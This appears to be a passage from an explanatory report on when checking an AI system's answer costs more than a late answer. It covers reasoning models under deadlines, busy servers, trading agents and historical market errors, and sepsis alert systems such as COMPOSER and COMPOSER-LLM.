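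Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more expensive model from the same company, showed no clear effect. Its regret was 0.062 when it answered directly and 0.047 when it reasoned, and the interval for the difference included zero. The advantage of reasoning grew by 0.015 between the short and long deadlines, but that interval also included zero. Sonnet's direct answers were already about as good as Haiku's reasoned ones, so it may have had little benefit from reasoning to lose under a deadline. Effects of a few hundredths remain possible.

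Models from other companies also lose good answers to delay. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone whose clock keeps running while the model works. One task is to message some colleagues and order a cab if nobody replies within three minutes. GPT-5, a 2025 model, completed 5.2% of such timed tasks at minimal effort, 2.3% at low effort and none at high effort. On tasks that mainly required a long series of actions, more effort raised its score from 31.9% to 69.2%. When the clock stopped counting the model's working time, GPT-5 at high effort completed 34.4% of the timed tasks. The test does not compare the value of late and on-time answers, but it shows that delay can make a capable model fail every timed task it would otherwise have completed.

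### Choosing a model for a deadline

Barazandeh and colleagues also compared four Anthropic models in six configurations. They sorted samples using two simple rules, one that uses only the latest quality reading and one that uses the average. Samples were easy if both rules chose correctly, conflicting if only one did, and hard if neither did. The test used 160 samples of each kind, although only 2.5% of ordinary samples are hard. The best possible average gain was 0.476.

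| Configuration | Gain by 2.1 s | By 4 s | By 10 s | By 60 s | Cost per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5, direct | 0.097 | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.099 | $0.26 |
| Haiku 5.5, reasoning | 0.062 | 0.221 | 0.258 | 0.258 | $0.37 |
| Sonnet 5.5, direct | 0.284 | 0.300 | 0.307 | 0.307 | $5.23 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning | 0.047 | 0.161 | 0.439 | 0.454 | $18.51 |
| Opus 5.5, reasoning, paid faster output | 0.217 | 0.438 | 0.457 | 0.461 | $38.14 |
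| Fable 5.1, reasoning | 0.177 | 0.204 | 0.282 | 0.420 | $52.02 |

Sonnet answering directly did best at 2.1 seconds, and Opus with faster output did best from 4 seconds on. Standard Opus nearly matched it by 10 seconds at half the price. Opus chose correctly on 88% of hard decisions, but its median time rose from 2.8 seconds on easy decisions to 7.8 on hard ones. At 2.1 seconds, no configuration gained more than 0.044 out of a possible 0.422 on hard decisions.

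Late answers were not always the valuable ones. Multiplying the averages overstated the gain from Haiku's reasoning by 0.074, and differences in difficulty explained about half of that error. For standard Opus, the error was close to zero. For Fable, multiplying the averages understated the gain by 0.026, but the error almost disappeared in comparisons within each level of difficulty.

The error also rarely changed which model to buy. The researchers chose a configuration using half the decisions, tried different deadlines and values for a sample, and scored the choice on the other half. Multiplying the averages led to a different choice than the correct calculation in only 4 of 42 combinations, and in none of those was the difference in score clearly above or below zero. An operator who only wants to rank models may therefore be able to multiply the averages. One who needs to know how much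 value a model will deliver should record each answer's value and arrival time together, count late answers as zero, and average the results.

Operators can also request a direct and a reasoned answer at the same time and use the reasoned one only if it arrives by the deadline. On recorded Haiku answers, this gained an average of 0.0077 per decision across five deadlines, compared with the better single mode at each deadline, and cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. In a live test on 600 new samples, the estimated gain was 0.0125, but its interval narrowly included zero.

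### A busy server makes more answers late

A model's speed also depends on how many other requests its server is handling. Barazandeh and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B, a small model with downloadable weights, on a single graphics processor and sent it either 8 or 56 requests at once. The share of reasoned answers that were valid and met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2% with 8 requests to 1.4% with 56, as the average answer time rose from 39 seconds to 87.

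Of the 48 extra seconds, the model spent 40 generating the answer and only about 8 passed before its first token. A server can work on many answers at once, but each one then progresses more slowly. An answer of *n* tokens meets a deadline *s* only if roughly

*n* ≤ *r*(*s* − *t*₀)

where *t*₀ is the time until the first token and *r* is the number of tokens per second after that. With 8 requests, *r* was 35.8 and *t*₀ was about 2 seconds, which left room for about 1,500 tokens. With 56 requests, *r* fell to 17.4 and *t*₀ rose to about 10 seconds, leaving room for only about 600. Half the reasoned answers needed more than about 1,260.

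With the same change in load, the value delivered by the reasoned answers fell from 0.194 per decision to about zero, while the server's total output tripled from 140 to 438 tokens a second. An operator watching only total output would think the system was doing better. Direct answers, which were only seven tokens long, all arrived in time and delivered 0.281 at both loads.

The slowdown occurred only when requests arrived in a burst. When 56 simulated laboratories sent ordinary requests without reasoning, about one every two seconds in total, the processor had spare capacity. Haiku ran on its provider's servers, and its median response time did not increase when requests rose from one every two seconds to five a second.

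### Emergencies that send many requests at once

An emergency could produce such a burst, although this is an inference, because the experiment made its requests simultaneous by design. One failure can set off many alarms. *AlertGuardian* (Yu, Mai and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of more than 200 systems studied at a large internet company, over 70% averaged at least 200 alerts a minute. According to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*, customers can have its incident agent start investigations automatically from support tickets or alarms. If many alarms each started an investigation on the same servers, every investigation would slow down when engineers had the least time to wait. The longest investigations would miss the decision window first, and if Haiku's pattern holds, they would include some of the most useful ones.

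The servers that companies share vary in speed. *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?* (2025) timed several providers' models and found that latency could vary by a factor of up to 69 for the same question and answer length. *WANSpec* (2026) collected more than 900,000 timings of an older Claude model across several regions and attributes differences in delay mainly to queues at busier sites. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) analyzed a year of traffic on another platform and found that most of a request's time goes into generating the answer, so slower generation would delay long answers most there too.

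If the provider fails, agents can prolong the failure by retrying. *FailureAtlas* (2026) describes how agents that all retry after the same fixed interval send waves of requests that keep the provider at its limit. It recommends that each agent wait longer after each failed attempt and add a random delay.

A large provider could probably handle one shop's emergency, but an outage affecting thousands of its customers would be harder. Limits and filters also help. AWS lets each agent space, the unit in which a customer sets up the agent, run three investigations at once by default. This protects the servers, but a fourth investigation can't run at the same time unless the customer raises the limit. Yu and colleagues used a small conventional model to filter out about 95% of alerts, partly because language models were too slow. A system that raises 200 alerts a minute would still have about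 ten left each minute.

The load experiment suggests another precaution: having agents answer directly when requests pile up and save reasoning for a few urgent cases. With 56 requests at once, direct answers still arrived after 14 seconds on average. In a separate test, switching 42 of the other requests to reasoning slowed direct answers by only 0.15 seconds.

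## In trading, when does checking cost more than being wrong?

Checking a trade costs more than being wrong when the profit lost during the check is larger than the loss the check would prevent. This is most likely when the news is reliable and other traders have it too. A trader who already holds the stock can lose money by waiting, as well as miss a gain. Language models are too slow for the fastest trading, so the choice arises only when the chance to profit lasts for seconds or longer.

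### Why speed pays

An exchange fills orders in sequence. If someone briefly offers a share for less than it is worth, the first buyer gets the low price, and that purchase helps push the price back up toward the share's value. The next buyer pays more or finds no shares left.

Suppose an agent reads that one company is about to buy another, and the report is true with probability *q*. Trading at once gains *G* if the report is true and loses *L* if it is false. A check would settle the question, but by then the trade would gain only a share *s* of *G*. The expected profits are

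trade now: *qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*

check, then trade only if the report is true: *qsG*

Checking therefore costs more than being wrong if

*q*(1 − *s*)*G* > (1 − *q*)*L*

The left side is the gain lost by waiting, and the right side is the loss avoided by checking. This is the earlier stopping rule, where the cost of delay is the drop in profit.

If the report is 70% likely to be true and *G* and *L* are both $1,000, the check avoids an expected loss of $300. It is worth making unless more than 43% of the gain disappears during the check. If the report is 95% likely to be true, the check avoids an expected loss of only $50, and it isn't worth making if the delay loses a little over 5% of the gain. But if acting on a false report would cost $5,000, the agent shouldn't trade on the 70% report unchecked, however fast the price is moving.

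### Trading speed against quality in HFTBench

*Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces HFTBench, a trading simulation built to measure how much quality a language model should give up for speed. It replays second-by-second prices of Nvidia and Amazon shares from August 5, 2024, when stock markets fell sharply around the world. Each agent starts with $10,000 and decides whether to trade when the gap between buying and selling prices exceeds 2%. The simulated exchange ranks agents by response time and gives faster ones better prices, an advantage that shrinks linearly as response time increases.

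The agents were versions of Qwen2.5, a family of models with downloadable weights. Kang and colleagues sped them up by storing numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 does little damage, while 4 bits is faster still but often ruins the answers. Their method, FPX, uses 4 bits only in the layers that tolerate it best. It runs each layer on sample text at both precisions and measures the relative error

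*ε* = ‖*A*₁₆ − *A*₄‖ ÷ ‖*A*₁₆‖

where *A*₁₆ and *A*₄ are the layer's outputs at 16 and 4 bits. A chosen share of layers, those with the smallest errors, then gets 4 bits, and the rest get 8.

| Model size (parameters) | Precision | Response time | Return on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 16 bits | 1.302 s | 17.20% |
| 14 billion | 8 bits | 0.801 s | 23.14% |
| 14 billion | 20% of layers at 4 bits | 0.713 s | 26.52% |
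| 14 billion | 40% of layers at 4 bits | 0.623 s | 12.93% |
| 14 billion | 60% of layers at 4 bits | 0.558 s | 0% |
| 7 billion | 16 bits | 0.619 s | −3.28% |
| 7 billion | 8 bits | 0.394 s | −12.94% |
| 7 billion | 10% of layers at 4 bits | 0.386 s | −7.25% |

The 26.52% that the paper's abstract describes as an improvement in daily yield is the total return. The improvement was 3.4 percentage points over the 8-bit version and 9.3 over the 16-bit one.

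Speed helped only a model that could already trade profitably. The 7-billion-parameter model lost money at every setting, and it lost more at 8 bits than at 16, even though its response time fell by about a third. When both models answered in about 0.62 seconds, the larger one gained 12.93% and the smaller one lost 3.28%. By contrast, in a fighting game that Kang and colleagues also tested, a 3-billion-parameter model did best with answers in about 0.2 seconds.

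The pricing rule guarantees that slowness costs money, so HFTBench can't show whether it does in a real market, or how much. The rule also lets slow agents make trades that somebody else would probably have made first on a real exchange. Kang and colleagues say that other traders close such gaps within milliseconds, while the fastest model in the table took 386 milliseconds. The results cover two stocks on one day, and the researchers reported the best compression setting for each model after trying several, so FPX's advantage could be smaller on another day.

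### How slow are current trading agents?

Trading systems that use several agents are much slower than the models in HFTBench. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) reviews 15 trading systems based on language models. Model response time and data fetching delay all 15, and communication between agents adds further delay in ten. The most widely used framework, TradingAgents, takes over four minutes to reach a decision. The review gives typical latencies of under a tenth of a second for algorithmic trading, about one second for intraday trading, and about ten seconds for positions held for days.

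Four minutes probably matters little to an investor who plans to hold a share for months, but tests should still account for it. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) found that delaying agents' actions systematically harmed their performance, and took this as evidence that the agents were responding to current market signals rather than guessing. Many tests leave out such frictions. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 80 systems that had produced trades in a simulation, a historical replay or a live market. Only 47 reported explicit transaction costs, and the same number specified how their orders would execute. A test that fills every order at the price the agent first saw leaves out any price change that happens while the agent is thinking.

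A smaller model won't necessarily fix the delay, because much of it can come from the checks. *FORCE-Bench* (2026) tests agents on financial research, which is less urgent than trading. When researching a company's performance, three providers' models took similar times, averaging 91–109 seconds, because each had to make a long series of tool calls. Their scores fell steeply under a 60-second limit.

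Making the check faster can work better than dropping it. *Agent Memory with Episodic Retrieval for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) describes a trading agent that looks up similar market conditions from its past. Searching by numerical indicators instead of text cut each lookup from about 3.1 seconds to 0.006 and improved predictions of price direction by 2–11 percentage points across five assets. The agent's models still need time to respond, but dropping the lookup would save almost no time.

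### Trading on a raw signal or a checked one

A check is also worth less if other traders move the price before it is finished. *False News, Informational Efficiency, and Price Reversals* (Dugast and Foucault, 2014) models traders who can act on news immediately and risk that it is false, or check it first and risk that the price already reflects it. Dugast and Foucault developed the model further in *Data Abundance and Asset Price Informativeness* (2017).

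In the 2017 version, an asset will turn out to be worth either $1 or nothing, with equal probability, so its price starts at 50 cents. A *raw signal* in the first period reveals the true value with probability *θ* and is otherwise pure noise. One period later, a *processed signal* shows whether the raw signal was noise.

A dealer sets the price in each period after seeing the total of all orders. Some orders come from traders with a signal and others from people trading for unrelated reasons. As more traders use the raw signal, the total becomes more likely to reveal it. When it does, the price jumps to (1 + *θ*)/2 on good news or falls to (1 − *θ*)/2 on bad news.

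Let *α*₁ be the number of traders using the raw signal and *α*₂ the number using the checked one, each as a fraction of the uninformed traders and no greater than 1. Before they pay for their signals, their average profits per share are

raw: (*θ*/2)(1 − *α*₁)

checked: *α*₁*θ*(1 − *θ*)(1 − *α*₂) + (1 − *α*₁)(*θ*/2)(1 − *α*₂/(2 − *θ*))

The profit of a trader who checks first comes partly from cases where the price has already moved and partly from cases where it hasn't. If the price has moved and the signal was genuine, she can still buy, but the price already includes much of the news. If the price has moved and the signal was noise, she profits by trading against the mistake.

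With *α*₁ and *α*₂ both at 0.5, the formulas give these profits:

| Chance that the raw signal is genuine | Profit from trading at once | Profit from checking first |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 7.5 cents | 10.5 cents |
| 50% | 12.5 cents | 14.6 cents |
| 75% | 18.8 cents | 15.9 cents |
| 90% | 22.5 cents | 14.5 cents |

Trading at once becomes more profitable than checking first when the raw signal is genuine more than about 63% of the time, assuming equal numbers of both kinds of trader. A mistake can also be cheap for a trader whose order doesn't move the price. Someone who buys on noise at 50 cents gets an asset worth 50 cents on average. If *θ* is 75% and the price has jumped to 87.5 cents, the same mistake costs 37.5 cents.

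The model also predicts reversals. The price moves in both periods with probability *α*₁*α*₂. The second move continues the first if the signal was genuine and reverses it if it was noise, so the chance of a reversal is (1 − *θ*)*α*₁*α*₂. In the 75% row, that chance is about 6%. The 2014 paper predicts that cheaper fast trading will make prices reflect information better and also cause more "mini-flash crashes", large moves that quickly reverse.

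The 2017 paper adds a less obvious danger: cheap raw signals can reduce checking or end it. If the raw signal is genuine more than about 29% of the time, making it cheaper reduces demand for the checked one. In one numerical example, the number of traders who check falls gradually and then drops suddenly to zero, because their profits no longer cover the cost of producing the checked signal. Nobody then corrects a price that moved on noise. A language model's quick reading of the news would be a raw signal of this kind, so widespread use could have the same effect.

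### When algorithms misread the news

Errors by news-reading software have caused reversals like those in the model. RavenPack, a news-analytics company, rates how relevant each Dow Jones article is to a company and whether the news is good or bad. Its ratings reach subscribers about 0.3 seconds after the article. In *First to “Read” the News*, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) used a later, more accurate version of the software to find articles that the version in use at the time had wrongly rated as highly relevant.

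Share prices reacted to those articles and then corrected after about 30 seconds. A 2018 version of *First to "Read" the News* describes the distortions as small. An agent that took 80 seconds to search the web would have avoided the mistake but finished too late to profit from correcting it.

Correct ratings made prices react faster. Von Beschwitz and colleagues compared relevant articles that the old software had recognized with those it had missed. For the recognized articles, the share of the two-minute price reaction that came in the first five seconds was 1.3 percentage points higher, or about a tenth more than the average. This difference did not appear in the years before RavenPack launched, which makes it more likely that the ratings caused it.

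Traders also relied more on ratings that had a good record. When RavenPack had recently been one standard deviation more informative about an industry, its effect on prices in the first five seconds almost doubled. This suggests that traders could check sources without delaying a trade by measuring each source's accuracy in advance and acting immediately only on those that have been accurate.

### The false tweet of April 2013

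A source with a good record can still publish false news if somebody takes it over. At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on April 23, 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to announce "Two explosions in the White House and Barack Obama is injured", as KQED reported. The Dow Jones Industrial Average fell from 14,697 to 14,554 and then quickly recovered, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Business Insurance's *Hackers seize AP Twitter feed, send market moving bogus message* puts the fall at 0.98% and reports that the three-minute plunge briefly erased $136.5 billion from the value of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The Associated Press (2013) denied the report at 1:12 p.m.

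Speed mattered even though the news was false. Anyone who sold at 14,697 and bought back at 14,554 made a profit, while anyone who did the reverse lost about 1%, or nearly $10,000 on a $1 million holding. Those who waited five minutes without trading lost almost nothing.

It isn't clear how much of the selling was automatic. Von Beschwitz and colleagues note that some commentators blamed algorithms and others mainly human traders. *The Economist*, quoted by Dugast and Foucault, suggested that algorithms should look for several sources before acting. An 80-second search could have finished before the plunge ended. But finding no second report would have been only weak evidence that the first was false, since true news often starts with one source too.

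### Staying out of a trade and holding a losing position

An agent with no position can always stay out. It may miss a profit, but silence can't reduce the money it has. If it already holds shares that are losing value, staying silent means keeping them, and the loss can grow every second.

Suppose an agent holds $100,000 of shares when a report accuses the company of fraud, and the report is 70% likely to be true. If it is true, the holding will lose $100 a second until the agent sells, up to a total of $10,000. If it is false, selling and buying back will cost $1,000. Selling at once therefore has an expected cost of $300, from the 30% chance that the report is false. Checking for 80 seconds first has an expected cost of $5,600, from the 70% chance of losing $8,000. Any check longer than about 4.3 seconds has a higher expected cost than selling at once. The agent should sell at least some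 of the shares first and check afterward.

A missed gain of $1,000 and a loss of $1,000 each leave a trader $1,000 short of the best possible result. But repeated losses can use up a trader's capital or force a sale, which missed gains can't do on their own.

But a falling price doesn't prove that waiting will be expensive. In Dugast and Foucault's model, past price moves don't predict future ones, because the dealer's price already reflects all public information. Selling makes sense only if the agent has reason to think that the price doesn't yet reflect the news, or if it can't bear the risk of a further fall. People who sold at the bottom on April 23, 2013 took losses that they would have recovered by holding.

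*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* found that none of the systems it reviewed had a fast way to interrupt the model's normal decision process in a crash. TradingAgents would have taken longer to reach one decision than the 2013 plunge lasted. TradingGroup lets users set a *stop-loss*, a price at which the system sells to limit losses. A stop-loss can act quickly because it needs no judgment from the model, but it may also sell on a false report.

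### Knight Capital and checks before an order goes out

Leaving a position unattended costs a trader most when the trader's own software is making it larger. On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital switched on new code that it had installed incorrectly, which activated an old, defective function in the program that sent its orders to the market. The program no longer detected when it had filled an order. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2013), it sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes in response to 212 customer orders.

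By the time it stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. The firm lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million for each minute it sent the orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* recounts that Knight kept sending them while its technology staff looked for the cause. Stopping first would have delayed some customers' trades, but every minute of diagnosis added to the unwanted positions.

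Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 emails that identified an error. Nobody acted on them. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that staff generally didn't read these messages when they arrived because they weren't designed as alerts.

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, two years earlier. The rule requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to control risks before their orders reach it. Knight had no adequate check that compared outgoing orders with incoming ones, and its limits on how much capital it could risk did not stop the orders. The firm paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

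The rule is in effect a verify-first policy, with checks simple enough for a computer to run on every order. Comparing two order counts takes far less time than finding a software fault. Blocking a valid order by mistake makes a customer wait, whereas a missed error cost Knight $460 million. But because these checks catch orders that are too large or repeated, they wouldn't necessarily stop an agent from making a normal-sized trade on false news.

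### What regulators say about AI agents that trade

The market access rule is still in force. In July 2025 the SEC asked for comments on extending the rule's record-keeping requirements. PolicyRisk's *SEC Proposes Extending Broker Risk Management Record-Keeping* (2025) notes that brokers must review their controls regularly and have their chief executive certify them each year.

FINRA, the organization that oversees US brokers, made AI agents a new focus of its 2026 report. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) says the report also describes logging AI systems' prompts and outputs and having people check regularly for errors. In January 2026, FINRA's Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, listed agents that execute trades among the types firms were starting to explore. He wrote that the post created no new requirements and that existing rules still applied. The seven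 risks he listed include agents acting without human approval, but not delay.

Ordinary investors can already use such agents. In May 2026, the brokerage Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to its trading service. The agents can place trades without a manual trigger, and customers receive a notification of each trade, according to Quartz (2026). Wealth Professional's *AI agents can now trade your stocks* reported Robinhood's warning that agents can misread instructions and act on outdated data. Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee have since asked the SEC's chairman for the agency's view. Law360's *Dem Lawmakers Probe SEC On Brokerage AI Agents* quotes their concerns about investor protection and market integrity.

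Robinhood says agents will show customers a preview of an order "when appropriate". A preview lets the customer catch a misunderstanding, but the agent's data gets older while the customer reviews it. In the approval experiment described earlier, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide.

A *limit order*, which trades only at a stated price or better, removes part of that risk. If the share the agent is trying to buy has risen above the limit by the time the customer approves, the order doesn't go through, and the customer misses a trade instead of overpaying. The limit doesn't protect the customer if the good news behind the order turns out to be false, because the price will fall below the limit and the order will go through.

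## In clinical care, can advice be both checked and in time?

Clinical advice can usually be both checked and in time, because clinical decisions usually leave minutes or hours and software can finish a check much sooner. When advice comes late, the check is often not the cause. A sepsis alert may have to wait until a nurse opens the patient's chart, and advice on a prescription can arrive within three seconds and still be too late if the clinician has already told the patient what to take. Two deployed systems illustrate this. COMPOSER predicts sepsis in two emergency departments in San Diego, and AI Consult reviews clinicians' notes at a chain of clinics in Kenya. The main studies of both leave open how much it would help to answer faster.

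### How COMPOSER decides not to answer

COMPOSER is a neural network that estimates every hour whether a patient will develop sepsis within the next four hours. It uses vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how it is designed to withhold a prediction when a patient's data look unfamiliar. This can happen because someone entered a wrong value, because tests are missing, or because the hospital treats patients unlike those in the training data.

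COMPOSER keeps two sets of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. Before calculating a risk, it measures how closely the new data match each set. If they match neither well enough, it abstains and returns "indeterminate" instead of a score. At a second hospital system, it raised 78% fewer false alarms than a simpler neural network in the emergency department and 86% fewer in intensive care.

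Across more than six million predictions, COMPOSER abstained about 20% of the time for patients without sepsis and 8% of the time for patients with it. An abstention usually delays an alert without preventing it, because the system tries again an hour later with new data. In a typical group of patients, about 1% of those with sepsis received nothing but "indeterminate" results during the hours when an alert would have counted.

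It is less clear what a nurse should do with an "indeterminate" result. The 2021 paper concedes that staff have no obvious reason to treat it differently from a low score. It suggests sorting these cases by cause, so that missing data could prompt a new laboratory test. Staff would then know what evidence the system needs. Without that information, a nurse could mistake "indeterminate" for a sign that the patient is well.

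The same paper indicates roughly how much time there is for checking. When the researchers replayed emergency department records, COMPOSER's alerts came a median of one hour before doctors first suspected an infection and 2.1 hours before they ordered antibiotics. In intensive care, the alerts came 12.2 hours before the antibiotics order. A check that took a few minutes would use little of the time before antibiotics were ordered, but an hour-long check could use about half of the 2.1 hours in the emergency department.

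### From the alert to the antibiotic

COMPOSER, a deep learning model that predicts sepsis, went live in San Diego in December 2022. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps between a change in a patient's condition and the staff's response. The software collects data once an hour, so a new laboratory result waits half an hour on average for the next score. If the score is high enough, an alert appears, but only when a nurse opens that patient's chart. The nurse can answer that there is no sign of infection, that treatment is already under way, or that she will notify a doctor immediately. The first answer silences the alert for eight hours, and either of the others silences it for twelve.

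Nurses said they would notify a doctor in more than half of cases, and they closed only about 6% of alerts without answering. Boussina and colleagues estimated that an 80-year-old man with typical illnesses would wait 7.7 hours for antibiotics after arriving if the nurse chose to notify a doctor, and 14.5 hours if she saw no sign of infection. Nurses probably chose according to how ill the patient looked, so the message itself may not have saved seven hours. But both waits are far longer than any plausible computing time.

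In the five months after COMPOSER launched, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in the hospital. A statistical model based on the previous two years predicted 11.4% without it, which implies that 22 more patients survived. This evidence is limited because the study had no control group and only one of the two hospitals showed a clear improvement. The death rate before the launch was 10.3%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the model's prediction that the rate would otherwise have risen.

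Randomized trials of other alert systems suggest that alerts can save lives. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the sepsis guideline described earlier, cites a trial with 60,055 patients in which electronic alerts, staff training and feedback reduced deaths in the hospital by about 15%. In a smaller trial it cites, patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 when a sepsis warning was displayed in their record and sent to the emergency department's pharmacist. Sending the warning to someone who would act on it may therefore have saved more time than a faster model could.

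### Checking only the uncertain alerts

Most of COMPOSER's alerts are false. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes COMPOSER-LLM, which adds a language model to reduce the number of false alerts. A risk score above 0.75 triggers an alert at once. For a score from 0.5 to 0.75, the language model first reads the patient's notes, and the alert goes out only if the notes support it. A score below 0.5 triggers nothing.

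The check doesn't ask the language model for a diagnosis. It asks whether the notes contain evidence of each of 51 signs, such as fever, low blood pressure or a positive flu test. For each sign, the software finds the five most relevant passages, the model answers three times, and the majority answer stands. A separate calculation then ranks sepsis against 18 conditions that can resemble it, including heart failure and a blood clot in the lung. For a condition *D* it uses Bayes' rule:

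*P*(*D* | signs) = *P*(*D*) × *P*(sign₁ | *D*) × *P*(sign₂ | *D*) × … ÷ *P*(signs)

Multiplying the probabilities treats the signs as independent of each other for a given condition. Fever and a fast pulse often occur together, so the calculation can count nearly the same evidence twice. An alert goes out if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the model also flags a suspected bacterial infection.

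Shashikumar and colleagues tested the system on records from late 2023, and then on 754 live emergency visits in May and June 2024:

| | COMPOSER alone | COMPOSER-LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases caught, past records | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Alerts that were right, past records | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Sepsis cases caught, live visits | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Alerts that were right, live visits | 25.1% | 58.2% |

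For every 100 patients with sepsis in the past records, COMPOSER alone caught 73 and raised about 250 false alerts. With the check, the system caught 72 and raised about 64 false alerts.

The design of the check made a large difference. When the researchers simply asked the language model whether the patient had sepsis, the system caught only 34.4% of cases, and 35.1% of its alerts were correct. Adding that check would have taken extra time and missed more than half of the patients whom COMPOSER alone would have caught.

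The scoring may make the full system look better than it would to a nurse. An alert goes out if sepsis is anywhere in the top five, but the paper counts an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if sepsis ranked first. A nurse could therefore receive a mistaken alert that is not counted as false. The test also included only patients whose risk score had exceeded 0.5 at least once, which leaves out any sepsis that COMPOSER missed completely.

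Some of the false alerts could still have been useful. Two physicians on the research team reviewed 50 of them and agreed that 31 of the patients had a suspected bacterial infection when the alert fired. Those patients might have needed antibiotics even though they did not develop sepsis.

### How much delay does the check add?

Shashikumar and colleagues did not measure the delay. They ran the live test in silent mode, meaning the software calculated alerts that staff never saw. The test therefore can't show whether the check would have sped up or delayed treatment.

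Reading the notes probably takes minutes at most. Asking about 51 signs three times each produces 153 short answers. If each took two seconds, the check would take about five minutes one answer at a time, and much less if the model worked on many at once. The hospital saved money by switching on the language model's server only when needed, about ten times a day. Starting the server adds time, which an operator could avoid by leaving it on.

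Waiting for a note or scan report could take longer, because the check can't start until one is written, and the researchers acknowledge that this may delay alerts. In the live test, the system read unfinished notes instead of waiting for complete ones, and its accuracy was about the same as on the past records. The accuracy figures leave out patients with no notes yet, because the system made predictions only once a note or scan report existed.

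The new thresholds could also make some alerts earlier. On its own, COMPOSER sends an alert at a score of 0.6. Now a patient who scores 0.55 can trigger an alert before reaching that score. But a patient who scores 0.65, who would have triggered an alert at once, now has to wait for the check. Without a comparison of alert times, nobody can tell whether alerts come earlier or later on average.

### What an hour costs a patient with sepsis

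How much a delay matters depends on how ill the patient is, and researchers disagree about patients who are not in shock. HealthDay's *NEWS2 Scores Can ID Patients With Suspected Sepsis Needing Timely Treatment* (2026) reports on a study by Rhee and colleagues of 71,593 patients at nine hospitals. The death rate among patients in shock was 1.5 percentage points higher for each additional hour before antibiotics, but the study found no such link among patients without shock when it considered them as a whole.

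However, many patients without shock were still very ill. Rhee and colleagues also sorted patients by a version of NEWS2, a British warning score based on measurements such as pulse and breathing rate. At scores of 7 or more, each hour of delay came with a death rate 0.4 percentage points higher, even in patients without shock. At lower scores, they found no link between delay and death.

A study in rural Thailand, *Pre-Referral Antibiotics and Mortality Among Adults With Sepsis* (2026), found a similar division. Patients in shock who received antibiotics before transfer to a larger hospital were much more likely to survive, but the study found no clear benefit for patients who were not in shock.

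Other studies suggest that delay harms a wider group. EMJ's *Delays in Sepsis Antibiotics Double Mortality Risk* describes an analysis by Philippon and colleagues in which patients treated after the first hour had twice the odds of dying, including those with normal blood pressure. The Hospitalist summarizes research at one hospital in which each hour without antibiotics raised the risk of shock, even when the first symptoms were mild or vague.

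Combining the studies has not settled the question. *Door-to-antibiotic time and mortality in patients with sepsis* (2024) pooled 42 studies with 190,896 patients. The odds of death were 17% lower with antibiotics in the first hour, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 33% lower to 4% higher.

One reason for the disagreement is that doctors treat the sickest patients first. In research that The Hospitalist describes, patients who looked sicker on arrival got antibiotics earlier and still went into shock more often. This can make early treatment look less useful than it is, and researchers can correct only for the differences between patients that they have measured.

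Randomized trials avoid this problem, but the relevant ones have been too small or have tested something else. Prescott and colleagues cite a trial of 872 patients in which a one-hour treatment protocol led to antibiotics being given 73 minutes sooner. The death rate was about a fifth lower with the protocol, but the result was compatible with anything from a halving to an increase of more than a third.

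The strongest evidence that doctors can add a check without harming patients comes from a trial of a blood test. Todd, Euden and colleagues (2026), in *Procalcitonin testing combined with NEWS2 evaluation compared with usual care*, randomly assigned emergency patients with suspected sepsis in England and Wales to usual care or to usual care plus a test for bacterial infection that takes under 20 minutes. About 48% of patients in both groups started intravenous antibiotics within three hours. After 28 days, 13.6% of the tested group had died, compared with 16.6% of the usual-care group. The researchers could not explain the lower death rate, since the test hadn't changed how many patients got early antibiotics. It is too early to credit the test with saving lives, but the trial gives no sign that the extra step caused deaths.

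### Is the check on a sepsis alert worth the wait?

We can use Rhee and colleagues' figures for a rough comparison if we assume that delay caused the extra deaths and that each minute of delay does equal harm. A five-minute check would then lead to one additional death per 800 patients in shock, or one per 3,000 very ill patients without shock. Waiting an hour for a note would lead to one per 67 and one per 250, respectively.

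We can apply this to the 72 of every 100 sepsis patients whom COMPOSER-LLM caught. If all of them were very ill but not in shock, and any delay to the alert delayed their antibiotics by the same amount, a five-minute check would cause about 0.02 deaths and an hour's wait about 0.3. The check removes around 186 false alerts. Each false alert takes up staff time and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics, which can cause drug reactions and encourage resistant bacteria. A five-minute delay seems reasonable for that benefit, but an hour is much harder to justify. An operator should therefore let the system read unfinished notes and send the alert unchecked if no notes appear within a few minutes.

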